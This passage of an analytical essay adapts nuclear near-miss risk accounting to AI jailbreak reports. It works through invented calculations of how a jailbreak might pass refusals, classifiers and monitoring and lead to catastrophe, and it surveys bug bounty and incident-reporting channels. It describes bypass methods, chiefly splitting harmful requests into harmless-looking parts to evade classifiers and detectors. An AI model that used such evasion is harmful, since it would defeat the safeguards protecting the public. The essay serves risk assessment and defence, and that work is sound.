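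The last near miss on the NRC's list was in 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel and possible faults in its emergency cooling. The NRC estimated the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000. The highest estimate on the list, 400 in 1,000, is for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started the fire, which damaged the cables of so many safety systems that one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling.

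### Adding the probabilities together

The NRC publishes a risk index that adds up the risk from all precursors and expresses it as an annual average per plant. The index includes the risk from a fault for the whole time it existed, whereas the count of precursors treats a week-long fault the same as a year-long one.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, go further and use the sum to estimate the frequency of core damage:

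$$\text{frequency} \approx \frac{\sum_i CCDP_i}{\text{reactor-years of operation}}$$

CCDP is the conditional core damage probability of each precursor (near miss), and a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If 1,000 near misses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, they should produce one damaged core on average.

This approach is attractive because accidents are rare. Wheatley and colleagues count five cases of core damage at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 3.3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The average mixes old plants with new ones and cannot show whether safety has improved. Precursors are much more common, so regulators can use them to estimate risk over shorter periods.

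But the sum can be badly wrong if analysts treat failures as certain while leaving successes at their normal probabilities. Plants like the invented one would lose outside power about 100 times in 5,000 reactor-years. If the generators fail independently, these outages would on average divide as follows.

| Generators | Events | Conditional probability of each | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
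| Both start | 81 | 0.0005 | 0.0405 |
| One fails | 18 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| Both fail | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 100 | | 0.1805 |

The correct expected number of damaged cores is 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05, so the sum is 3.6 times too high. The 0.0005 in the first row already allows for the chance that the generators will fail. The second and third rows count the same failures again when they happen.

Analysts could get the right answer in two ways. They could give all 100 events a probability of 0.0005, whatever the generators did, but this would ignore the evidence the events provide about the generators. Or they could treat successes as certain too, but this would leave very little data, since only the one event in which both generators failed would count, with a probability of 0.05.

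Adding faults found in tests makes the overcounting worse. Suppose each generator fails 10 per cent of the time because it is out of order for a tenth of the year. For the two generators, those faults would add about 0.000018 a year to the estimate, even if the plant never lost outside power. With the events in the table, the estimate would be about 0.000054 a year, more than five times the true frequency of 0.00001. The NRC avoids one form of double counting by using only the higher figure when a fault and a shutdown occur together, but this does not prevent overcounting in general.

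Wheatley and colleagues warn about a related error with accidents that did happen. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1, but the stuck valve might have closed, and the same circumstances would not have led to core damage every time. Wheatley and colleagues argue that using 1 in the sum overcounts the accident. The overcounting matters a great deal because Three Mile Island alone contributes about 2.3 in 10,000 a year to their estimate for the whole history of US plants.

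The sum can also be too low, because a plant model may lack the path an accident would take. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30 per cent of the US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Analysts can add a missing path once an event has revealed it, but not one that nobody has yet seen.

Even an unbiased sum can vary widely by chance when a few events dominate it. If the true average is two important precursors per decade, about one decade in seven will have none. Without its two important precursors, the total for 2015 to 2024 would have been 65 per cent lower, even if the plants had been no safer. The NRC found no statistically significant trend in its index over the decade and takes the absence of rising trends as evidence that its oversight works. With so few important events, it could easily have missed even a substantial change in risk.

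### Can the sums show a trend?

The programme's first report, in 1982, identified 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated a core damage frequency of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about 14 times lower, at 1.6 in 10,000.

Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the NRC kept changing how it selected events and modelled plants. The first models were standard event trees for the two main reactor types and made little allowance for differences between plants. By 1994 analysts had 75 models of individual plants. They had also begun to give plants credit for alternative equipment and procedures, which lowers the estimated risk of an otherwise identical event.

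This objection applies less to the first large fall, since analysts used the same selection criteria and process for 1980 and 1981 as for the earlier years. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, added protection, and fewer precursors with linked failures. A few very serious events in the earlier period, including Browns Ferry and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California that the NRC now puts at 0.3, may explain much of the difference. But plants made many changes after Three Mile Island, so some real improvement seems likely.

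Wheatley and colleagues use precursors to argue that core damage became about 100 times less frequent after Three Mile Island, and that its recent frequency at US plants is below 1 in 10,000 a year. They defend the method as a rough check on the whole industry, where an answer within a factor of ten is still useful. An error like the one in the invented example would be tolerable by that standard, and it would matter even less for a trend if it stayed about the same from year to year.

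They also find it reassuring that their recent estimate is similar to the frequencies from ordinary plant models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conditional probabilities for US precursors come from plant models too. If a model overstated the reliability of backup generators tenfold, both estimates could be too low. The precursors do provide an independent check on how often plants lose outside power, shut down unexpectedly or have equipment fail, but they are a much weaker check on defences that no event has yet tested.

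### What the calculation needs

The NRC can calculate these probabilities because engineers know how a reactor's defences fit together and have decades of data on how often the parts fail. The full model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland includes 21,730 basic events, such as equipment failures and human errors, and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Precursors also help engineers improve such models. If analysts cannot fit a recent event into the model, they know it is incomplete.

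Analysts also need reports of faults that did no harm, which companies have little reason to volunteer. Sattison lists fear of repercussions and the wish to protect proprietary information as barriers any precursor programme must overcome. The selection criteria should also stay the same from year to year. Otherwise, a rise in precursors might only mean that reviewers were including more kinds of event, as happened in the late 1990s when they began looking for long outages of equipment that had backups.

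Finally, the NRC knows how many reactors were operating and for how long. Ten losses of outside power in 500 reactor-years give the frequency of 0.02 a year used in the event tree, but ten in 5,000 reactor-years would give a tenth of that. Without the operating time, an analyst could still estimate how close one event came to core damage, but not how often to expect another. Public reports of jailbreaks usually have the same problem.

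## Calculating the conditional risk of a jailbreak

When nuclear analysts study a near miss, they take the failures that occurred as given and estimate the probability that the remaining defences would have failed too. Nobody appears to have published the same kind of analysis for AI safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) surveys related work, including an attempt to infer the causes of AI incidents with fault trees, but finding causes is a different task. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) comes closest. It multiplies five assumed probabilities to compare defences against AI agents that break out of a test. One reason for the gap may be that near misses and precursors in AI are "not well documented," according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22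 experts.

The calculation below is therefore a construction. Its inputs are invented, and they are useful mainly for showing which ones the answer depends on.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

The calculation needs an end state, the equivalent of core damage in a reactor. Here it is an attack that kills many people or cripples vital systems, and that would have failed without the model's help. For a reported jailbreak to lead to such an attack, six things must happen:

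1. Carry-over: the technique also makes the model comply with requests in a grave domain.
2. Classifier: the technique gets past that domain's classifier often enough to support a whole project.
3. Monitoring: the user finishes the work before the company bans the account or closes the gap.
4. Uplift: the answers supply something decisive that the attacker could not have obtained elsewhere.
5. Actor: someone with the intent and ability to carry out such an attack uses the technique.
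6. Attack: the attack succeeds.

The conditional risk is the product of the six probabilities:

$$P = p_{\text{carry}}\times p_{\text{class}}\times p_{\text{mon}}\times p_{\text{uplift}}\times p_{\text{actor}}\times p_{\text{attack}}$$

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. If the report shows that a defence failed, the analyst sets the probability of that failure to 1.

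The steps are not in chronological order, since a malicious actor would have to be involved from the start. The calculation is still valid as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule in nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and also notes that the factors need not follow the order of the attack. The monitoring input is therefore the chance that a person seriously pursuing such a project would escape detection, whether or not anyone is currently trying.

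### Three worked cases

| Step | Trivial jailbreak, public | Narrow jailbreak in a grave domain | Universal jailbreak, known to few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Uplift | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Actor | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Conditional risk | 7.5 in 10 billion | 7.5 in 100 million | 3 in a million |

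In the trivial case, someone has posted a way to make a chatbot swear. The invented inputs give this jailbreak a 50% chance of also overcoming refusals in a grave domain, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of then reliably getting past the classifier. Anyone can read the post, so the actor input is the highest of the three.

The narrow jailbreak has already produced an answer that the classifier should have blocked, so the carry-over and classifier inputs are both 1. But it unlocks only one kind of task, and help with that task is very unlikely to decide whether an attack succeeds. The universal jailbreak works on most requests in the domain, so its uplift input is 100 times as high. Few people know about it, so a capable attacker is less likely to use it.

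One universal jailbreak carries 4,000 times the risk of one trivial jailbreak, but there are usually many more trivial ones. Suppose a company has reports of 1,000 trivial jailbreaks, 20 narrow ones and one universal one, all exploiting different weaknesses. Together, the trivial jailbreaks contribute a risk of 0.75 in a million, the narrow ones 1.5 in a million and the universal one 3 in a million. The universal jailbreak therefore accounts for 57 per cent of the total risk, the narrow ones 29 per cent and the trivial ones 14 per cent.

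Weighting incidents by the harm they actually caused would give a very different answer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this for self-driving vehicles, with weights from 1 for a negligible incident to 50 for a severe one. If nobody was hurt in any of the 1,021 jailbreaks, each would get a weight of 1, and the universal jailbreak would account for about 0.1 per cent of the total weight.

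### Without the classifier

If the company had no classifier, the classifier input for the trivial jailbreaks would rise from 0.0001 to 1, increasing each report's conditional risk ten-thousandfold to 7.5 in a million. The other two figures would stay the same because the classifier had already failed in those cases. A trivial jailbreak would then carry two and a half times the risk of the universal one, since many more people know about it.

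Multiplying this figure by 1,000 reports is a mistake if they all exploit the same weakness. The result is 0.75 per cent, which would be alarming for a catastrophe. But with an actor input of 0.01 per report, the multiplication amounts to assuming that ten capable malicious actors will use the weakness, and a thousand screenshots of a swearing chatbot are no evidence that ten such people exist.

The company has one faulty condition, so the analyst should count it once, at about 7.5 in a million. The publicity might justify a higher actor input, but even if one capable attacker were certain to use the weakness, the risk would be 7.5 in 10,000, a tenth of the mistaken sum. As with a broken backup generator, the risk also depends on how long the fault lasts.

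According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), EU rules for financial firms aggregate related computer incidents that share a root cause. Jailbreak reports can also share a cause, but this can be hard to tell because prompts that look different may exploit the same gap. One practical test is to fix the weakness behind one report and see whether the technique in the other still works.

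The same rule applies when the classifier is working. If all 1,000 trivial reports came from a single weakness, they would contribute almost nothing to the total, and the universal jailbreak would account for two-thirds of it.

### Retesting a reported technique

A developer can measure the carry-over and classifier inputs by trying the reported technique on grave requests. A small authorised team would do this on a separate copy of the system and keep the results confidential. Outside testers could take part, but only the developer can switch off individual safeguards.

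The team first needs a suitable set of requests, such as the one described in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some level. In the paper's example, experts on the relevant threat write requests that represent realistic routes to harm. If the true answers would be too dangerous to handle, the team can use less hazardous substitutes, provided the safeguards treat them the same way.

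The team would then run the requests on four versions of the system:

- with all safeguards on and the requests put plainly, as a baseline;
- with the technique and only refusal training, to measure carry-over;
- with the technique and the classifier as well, to measure how often the classifier fails once refusals have failed;
- with no safeguards, to show what the model could have answered.

Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The same scale would work here, and would also show whether the jailbreak had made the answers worse. The team should decide beforehand what average score is enough to support a project.

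Testing only the exact prompt in the report would understate the risk, because an attacker whose first attempt failed could adapt the technique. Clymer and colleagues pay skilled testers for success and record how long they take. To test how quickly a company can patch a jailbreak, they also suggest giving altered versions of it to several testers. In a retest, testers could use similar variations to find out whether a small change would make a trivial technique dangerous.

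Carry-over is fairly easy to measure. If 50 of 100 trivial techniques overcome refusals on grave requests, the 95 per cent interval for the true share is about 40 to 60 per cent. The classifier input is much harder to measure, because successes should be very rare. Suppose the team retested all 1,000 trivial techniques and none passed both steps. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 60 times the combined input of 5 in 100,000 in the worked case. To rule out a rate above 5 in 100,000, the team would need to test about 60,000 separate techniques with no successes.

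This uncertainty can overturn the result. At 3 in 1,000, the trivial reports would account for 91 per cent of the total risk and the universal jailbreak for only 6 per cent. One universal jailbreak would still be about 67 times as serious as one trivial jailbreak, so the comparison between individual reports is much more reliable than the estimate of each group's share of the total.

Published tests give a rough idea of the classifier input, though they measure something slightly different. In Sharma and colleagues' automated test for chemical weapons, at most about 6 per cent of the attempts that would have overcome refusals also got past the classifiers. This rate is far higher than 0.0001, but it applies to single answers, and those attempts used techniques meant for grave requests.

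If each attempt had a 6 per cent chance of success, a project that needed ten answers would take about 170 attempts on average. The classifier would block about 160 of them, and each block would give the company a chance to notice the user. An unreliable classifier can still provide useful protection if somebody monitors what it blocks.

### Will monitoring catch the attacker?

The monitoring input of 0.3 rests mostly on judgement, although tests can narrow it. One way to estimate it is to treat the project as a race between the attacker and the company. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives a formula for this, written for AI systems that repeatedly attempt something catastrophic:

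$$P(\text{succeeds before being caught}) = \frac{P(\text{succeeds})}{P(\text{caught})+P(\text{succeeds})}$$

The same arithmetic works for a human attacker. If the attacker has a 3 per cent chance of finishing the work and a 7 per cent chance of getting caught each week, they have a 30 per cent chance of finishing before they are caught. The formula assumes the weekly chances stay the same. An attacker who escapes notice may learn how the monitoring works, which would make 30 per cent too low.

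Greenblatt's scheme, in which a project takes 100 queries, gives another check on the monitoring input. A 30 per cent chance that the whole project escapes detection means that monitoring catches only about 1.2 per cent of harmful queries. If monitoring caught 5 per cent, as Greenblatt supposed, the monitoring input would be 0.006 instead of 0.3, and all three conditional risks would fall by a factor of 50.

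Clymer and colleagues would measure part of this input, the delay caused by account bans, separately. When the system would have banned one of their main testers, the tester keeps the account and the developer adds time to the tester's score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

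The risk also depends on how quickly the developer patches a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, with inputs they invented. The simulated risk took three months to exceed the developer's threshold, so a fix within a month would have been fast enough. They assume that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. They also say that a month would be too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within days.

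### Estimating uplift

Experts would have to judge whether the model's help was decisive, since nobody can run the attack to find out. Clymer and colleagues make this judgement easier by converting the effect of safeguards into time. Let r be the number of requests the attacker needs answered, Q the number they can use per day, and E(r) the extra days they spend evading safeguards. Then

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

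where p_pre is the attacker's chance of success after a given time with an unguarded model, and p_post is the chance with safeguards in place. In other words, safeguards delay the attacker's progress without changing what each answer contributes.

Suppose an attacker can use five answers a day and will give up after 60 days. If every request needs a new narrow jailbreak that takes two days to find, each answer takes 2.2 days. The attacker gets about 27 answers, as many as an unguarded model would provide in five and a half days. With a universal jailbreak that takes 30 days to find but works every time, the attacker gets 150 answers, or 300 if someone else provides the jailbreak at the start.

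This supports giving the universal jailbreak a much higher uplift input than the narrow one, although it doesn't establish a factor of 100. The actual factor depends on how the chance of success grows with the number of answers. It could be more than 100 if the first 27 answers are nearly useless without the rest.

Clymer and colleagues' model covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend at least two weeks on an attempt. Skilled attackers may need only one missing piece, in which case a narrow jailbreak could help them as much as a universal one. Clymer and colleagues also assume that AI affects the risk only by saving time. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution.

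### Attackers and their chances

The actor input is probably the weakest, because companies rarely know how many people have the intent and skill for a catastrophic attack, and those people have strong reasons to hide. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues' ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability that a step would succeed. The researchers also asked language models to play the part of experts, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the models' estimates.

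Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their frequency. If a kind of attack had not occurred in 30 years, the rule of three would put its rate below about one attack every ten years. This bound is too loose to help much in choosing between 0.01 and 0.0001 for the actor input, and it reflects a period when attackers had weaker AI models or none.

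The last input, the chance that the attack succeeds, combines the chances of success at many smaller stages. Five stages with a 55 per cent chance each would give an overall chance of about 5 per cent. Murray, Quarks and colleagues break cyberattacks down this way, into up to 14 stages from a standard list of attackers' tactics. Jackson and colleagues point out that biological and other mass-casualty weapons have no equivalent standard list.

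Murray, Quarks and colleagues' cyber models cover roughly what happens after the monitoring step in the jailbreak calculation. The researchers assume that attackers already have unrestricted access to the AI model, because even the leading models could be jailbroken when they wrote. They say that the probability of getting this access could be added as another factor. Multiplying the carry-over, classifier and monitoring inputs gives an estimate of that probability, which is 0.3 for the universal jailbreak and 0.000015 for the trivial one. Treating access as certain was a reasonable simplification in 2025, but it fits poorly with FAR.AI's results for the best-defended systems in 2026.

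### Misuse without a jailbreak

Attackers may not need a jailbreak if they can get the same help through requests that look harmless one at a time. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 50 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They chose questions that safety-trained models usually refused, weak open models got wrong, and several strong models answered the same way. GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. When the researchers split the questions into harmless-looking parts, the figure rose to 50.6 per cent. The best conventional jailbreak in the study reached 18.7 per cent.

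A weak, unguarded model did little better than guessing on these questions, so the strong model's answers gave real uplift. But a correct choice on a test is much less than the decisive help that the uplift step requires. Newer models have also overtaken the ones in the study and may respond differently.

The results affect the jailbreak calculation in two ways. First, adding up the risk from jailbreak reports misses misuse that involves no jailbreak, so the sum is not the model's total misuse risk. Second, the calculation may overstate what a jailbreak adds. Suppose in 40 per cent of cases where a universal jailbreak would be decisive, the attacker could have got the same help from the same model without it. The uplift input should then be 0.06 instead of 0.1, and the conditional risk falls from 3 to 1.8 in a million. Regulators make a similar correction when they subtract a reactor's normal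 risk from the risk during a fault.

Split requests are also harder to monitor. Brown and colleagues scored detectors on how well they separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard detector that checked one request at a time scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. A detector that checked each user's most suspicious requests together scored 0.86, but it raised many more false alarms when harmful requests were only a small part of what a user asked.

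False alarms are a serious problem at the scale of a popular chatbot. If 10 out of 10 million users are planning an attack, a monitor that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag eight attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. The company would need a second stage of checks before it could ban anyone, and those checks would probably miss some of the attackers.

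### When defences fail together

Multiplying the six inputs gives the right answer only if each one takes account of the earlier steps. An analyst who measured each safeguard separately and multiplied the results could be badly wrong. If two safeguards each fail with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

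When p is 1 per cent and failures are uncorrelated, both safeguards fail once in 10,000 cases. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 11 in 10,000. If the same techniques always defeat both safeguards, the figure is 1 in 100, a hundred times the independent estimate. The retest avoids assuming that the classifier fails independently of refusals, because it counts only techniques that have already overcome refusals. A similar test for monitoring would use only conversations that had already got past the classifier.

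Other connections are harder to test. A skilled attacker is more likely both to escape monitoring and to succeed with the attack. Suppose that a tenth of capable attackers are experts, who escape monitoring 84 per cent of the time and succeed 41 per cent of the time. The rest escape 24 per cent of the time and succeed 1 per cent of the time. The averages are the 0.3 and 0.05 in the table, and their product is 0.015. But the true probability that an attacker both escapes and succeeds is

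$$0.1\times0.84\times0.41+0.9\times0.24\times0.01\approx 0.037$$

or about 2.4 times as high. The universal jailbreak's conditional risk would then be about 7 in a million.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues model this kind of connection by adding the shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, and making several steps depend on it. They left it out of their own cyber example for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. The number of possible connections also grows quickly, from 15 pairs for six inputs to 45 for ten, and experts would struggle to estimate a correlation for every pair.

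Analysts could start with the dependencies that would change the result most. For a trivial jailbreak, the most important dependence is between refusals and the classifier. If the classifier missed 1 per cent of the techniques that defeat refusals, instead of 0.01 per cent, the conditional risk of every trivial report would rise a hundredfold. A dependence between the classifier and monitoring matters less, because the monitoring input is already 0.3 and could rise by a factor of at most 3.3.

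### Ranges and false precision

A conditional risk of 3 in a million looks more exact than anyone could justify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical risk scores can create "a false sense of precision", particularly when people use them to compare domains. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop made the related objection that adding steps to a model can make its estimate look more accurate while making it depend on more guesses.

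The analyst should at least give ranges. In both of their papers, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. A computer then draws a value for each input from the resulting distributions, combines the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

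A simple version is possible by hand. Suppose the uplift, actor and attack inputs for the universal jailbreak could each be ten times too high or too low, with 90 per cent confidence. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the product could be wrong by a factor of

$$10^{\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2}} = 10^{1.73}\approx 54$$

in either direction. The range runs from about 6 in 100 million to 1.6 in 10,000. If the same limits applied as for reactors, the same jailbreak could fall below the threshold for a precursor or count as an important one. A sensible limit for attacks that kill many people would presumably be stricter than one for core damage, which a containment building may keep from hurting anyone.

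With these ranges, and with probabilities capped at 1, the average of the possible values is about 4 in 100,000, or 13 times the central estimate. The high values raise the average far more than the low values reduce it, so an analyst who reported only the central estimate would understate the expected risk.

These absolute figures are too uncertain to use in deciding whether a company may release a model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their own exact numbers for decisions, even though they put far more work into their estimates than went into these. Ziosi and colleagues consider risk modelling for advanced AI still immature, and list combining incident reports with studies of uplift among its unsolved problems.

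Comparisons are more reliable, because some errors cancel out. The monitoring and attack inputs are the same in all three worked cases, so changing either of them changes the total but not the shares. The uplift inputs do affect the shares. If a narrow jailbreak had a 1 per cent chance of being decisive instead of 0.1 per cent, the 20 narrow ones would account for 80 per cent of the total and the universal one for only 16 per cent. The 57 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on these inputs, but the conclusion that a missing classifier makes trivial jailbreaks far more dangerous depends only on the classifier having worked well before.

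Jackson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between uses of risk estimates. A regulator who sets a limit on risk needs cautious upper estimates, while a company deciding which weakness to fix first may need only a rough ranking. Several imperfect models can be useful for ranking weaknesses if they agree on the order, even when their estimates of total risk differ widely.

People who refuse to use numbers still have to guess. A company that ignores trivial jailbreaks because it trusts its classifier is guessing how reliable the classifier is, and an official who wants to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass is guessing about uplift. Writing these assumptions down lets others challenge them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that data can contradict a forecast that damage will rise tenfold much more easily than a forecast that it will rise "significantly".

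Broad bands would express the uncertainty more honestly than single figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe an alternative method in which Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihoods into bands that span orders of magnitude. With this method, an analyst might place the risk from the universal jailbreak between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, and publish the six inputs with the reasons for each. Bands can still mislead if the company picks the inputs, because halving three of them divides the result by eight. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to see the retest results and replace the company's guesses.

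## From jailbreak reports to rates and trends

Suppose a company receives 40 reports of jailbreaks in the first half of a year and 80 in the second. If people made 2 million attempts in the first half and 8 million in the second, the rate fell from 20 to 10 reports per million attempts even though the count doubled. Chance alone would not easily explain the fall, since the 95 per cent intervals for the two rates, about 14 to 27 and 8 to 12, do not overlap. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that the safeguards were getting worse.

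Nuclear regulators avoid this mistake by counting reactor-years, but outsiders rarely have an equivalent figure for jailbreak attempts.

Software security shows how strongly the number of reports depends on the effort put into searching. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Most of the software was presumably just as flawed in March, but the rise began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding such flaws.

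### Choosing a denominator

Companies can most easily supply their total number of queries, but most queries are harmless, and the harmless share can change. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats traffic as a stream in which each prompt has some probability of being harmful. If 1 query in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt and 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there is one success per 10 million queries. If a popular post led twice as many people to try, that rate would double, even if the safeguards had not changed.

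Attempts are a better denominator, but the company can only count the ones it recognises. It will tend to miss those that look most like ordinary requests, which may also be the most successful.

Organisers of a bounty programme can estimate how many hours testers worked. Sharma and colleagues divided their programme into short blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each tester was active, choosing the block length that best matched the hours testers reported in a survey. The programme produced 113 reports in an estimated 4,720 hours, or about one report every 42 hours. Sharma and colleagues warn that testers may have overstated their hours, in which case reports were more frequent.

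### Who reports, and what

Even a perfect count of attempts would leave a second unknown, the share of successes that anyone reports:

$$\text{reports} = \text{attempts}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{share reported}$$

The last factor differs greatly between trivial and grave jailbreaks. Suppose 100,000 people get a chatbot to swear and one in 1,000 posts the result, while ten people find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Two of the ten report it under a confidentiality agreement, and the rest keep it to themselves. The public then sees 100 harmless jailbreaks and none of the ones for biological weapons.

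People post jailbreaks that are funny or likely to attract attention, and professional researchers look for flaws that earn them money. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for exceptional security flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), and the security company Gray Swan offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A new prize can increase the number of reports even if the models haven't changed.

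Malicious users have good reason not to report the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a valuable jailbreak could also sell it on a black market, a risk Anthropic has raised. Developers may also prefer not to keep full records, because evidence that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them.

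AI-written reports also inflate the count. Technology companies complain of a flood of poorly researched reports written with AI, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). A company that counted reports before checking them would record a rise in jailbreaks even if people were only writing reports faster.

### Where the reports go

In late 2026, the place to report a jailbreak depended on whose model it was and what it had unlocked.

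OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March but excluded jailbreaks. It gave rude language and easily searchable information as examples of what it did not want. Since July, it has also run a continuous private programme that pays $50,000, twice the previous reward, for universal jailbreaks in biology.

Anthropic likewise excludes jailbreaks from its public bug bounty, though it provides an e-mail address for reporting them. It has a confidential bounty for jailbreaks related to mass-casualty weapons. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round that tested classifiers not yet deployed publicly, so the results did not apply to the systems people were using at the time. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model.

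| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None | |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal, in biology | Application and confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Application and confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, publication after coordination |
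| Anthropic, e-mail address | Any | Enough detail to reproduce the problem |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, disclosure programmes | None | |
| FLARE-AI | Any, for any developer | Few recipients so far |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternative reporting options in Google's products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but they cannot describe the technique that produced it. SpaceXAI refers people to an e-mail address.

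The confidentiality agreements keep the most serious findings from the public. Anthropic's terms for the weapons bounty forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. There are good reasons to keep a working technique secret until the developer has fixed it, but these rules also prevent outsiders from learning how many such techniques exist.

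FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an attempt to connect the channels for reporting AI flaws. Its designers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). A user fills in one form and can send the resulting report to several developers, incident databases and coordinators, including the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Staff there review each report and can alert every company whose product shares the flaw (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). At its release, the system was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

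The industry-wide clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also publish statistics for each model on the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them. Those statistics would still need to account for the effort spent testing each model, because otherwise the most heavily tested model might look like the least secure.

The law does little to fill the gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists the EU and California among the few jurisdictions that had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI by November 2025. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of "serious incidents" to national regulators. A California law enacted in September 2025 requires leading developers to report certain safety incidents and creates a hotline for the public. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025,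 requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties mainly cover events that have caused serious harm or clearly raised the risk of it, so an ordinary jailbreak that hurt nobody would not have to be reported. A nuclear plant, by contrast, must report a failed safety function even if nothing else went wrong.

A legal duty to report near misses might not work well by itself. Wei and Heim point out that a reporting system rarely works well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. US aviation separates the two purposes. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects voluntary safety reports on behalf of the regulator, keeps reporters anonymous and can offer them some protection from liability. Only three of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey allow anonymous reports.

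### What a usable report contains

A screenshot of a bad answer has almost none of the information an analyst needs. The table gives an invented example of a better report.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Technique family | Same family as 12 earlier reports | Counting weaknesses once |
| Layers passed | Refusals; no domain classifier involved | Estimating the remaining protection |
| Domain | Harassment | Separating trivial from grave |
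| Effort | Three hours, 140 attempts | Calculating a rate |
| Model version | Exact version, date, app and standing instructions | Comparing like with like |

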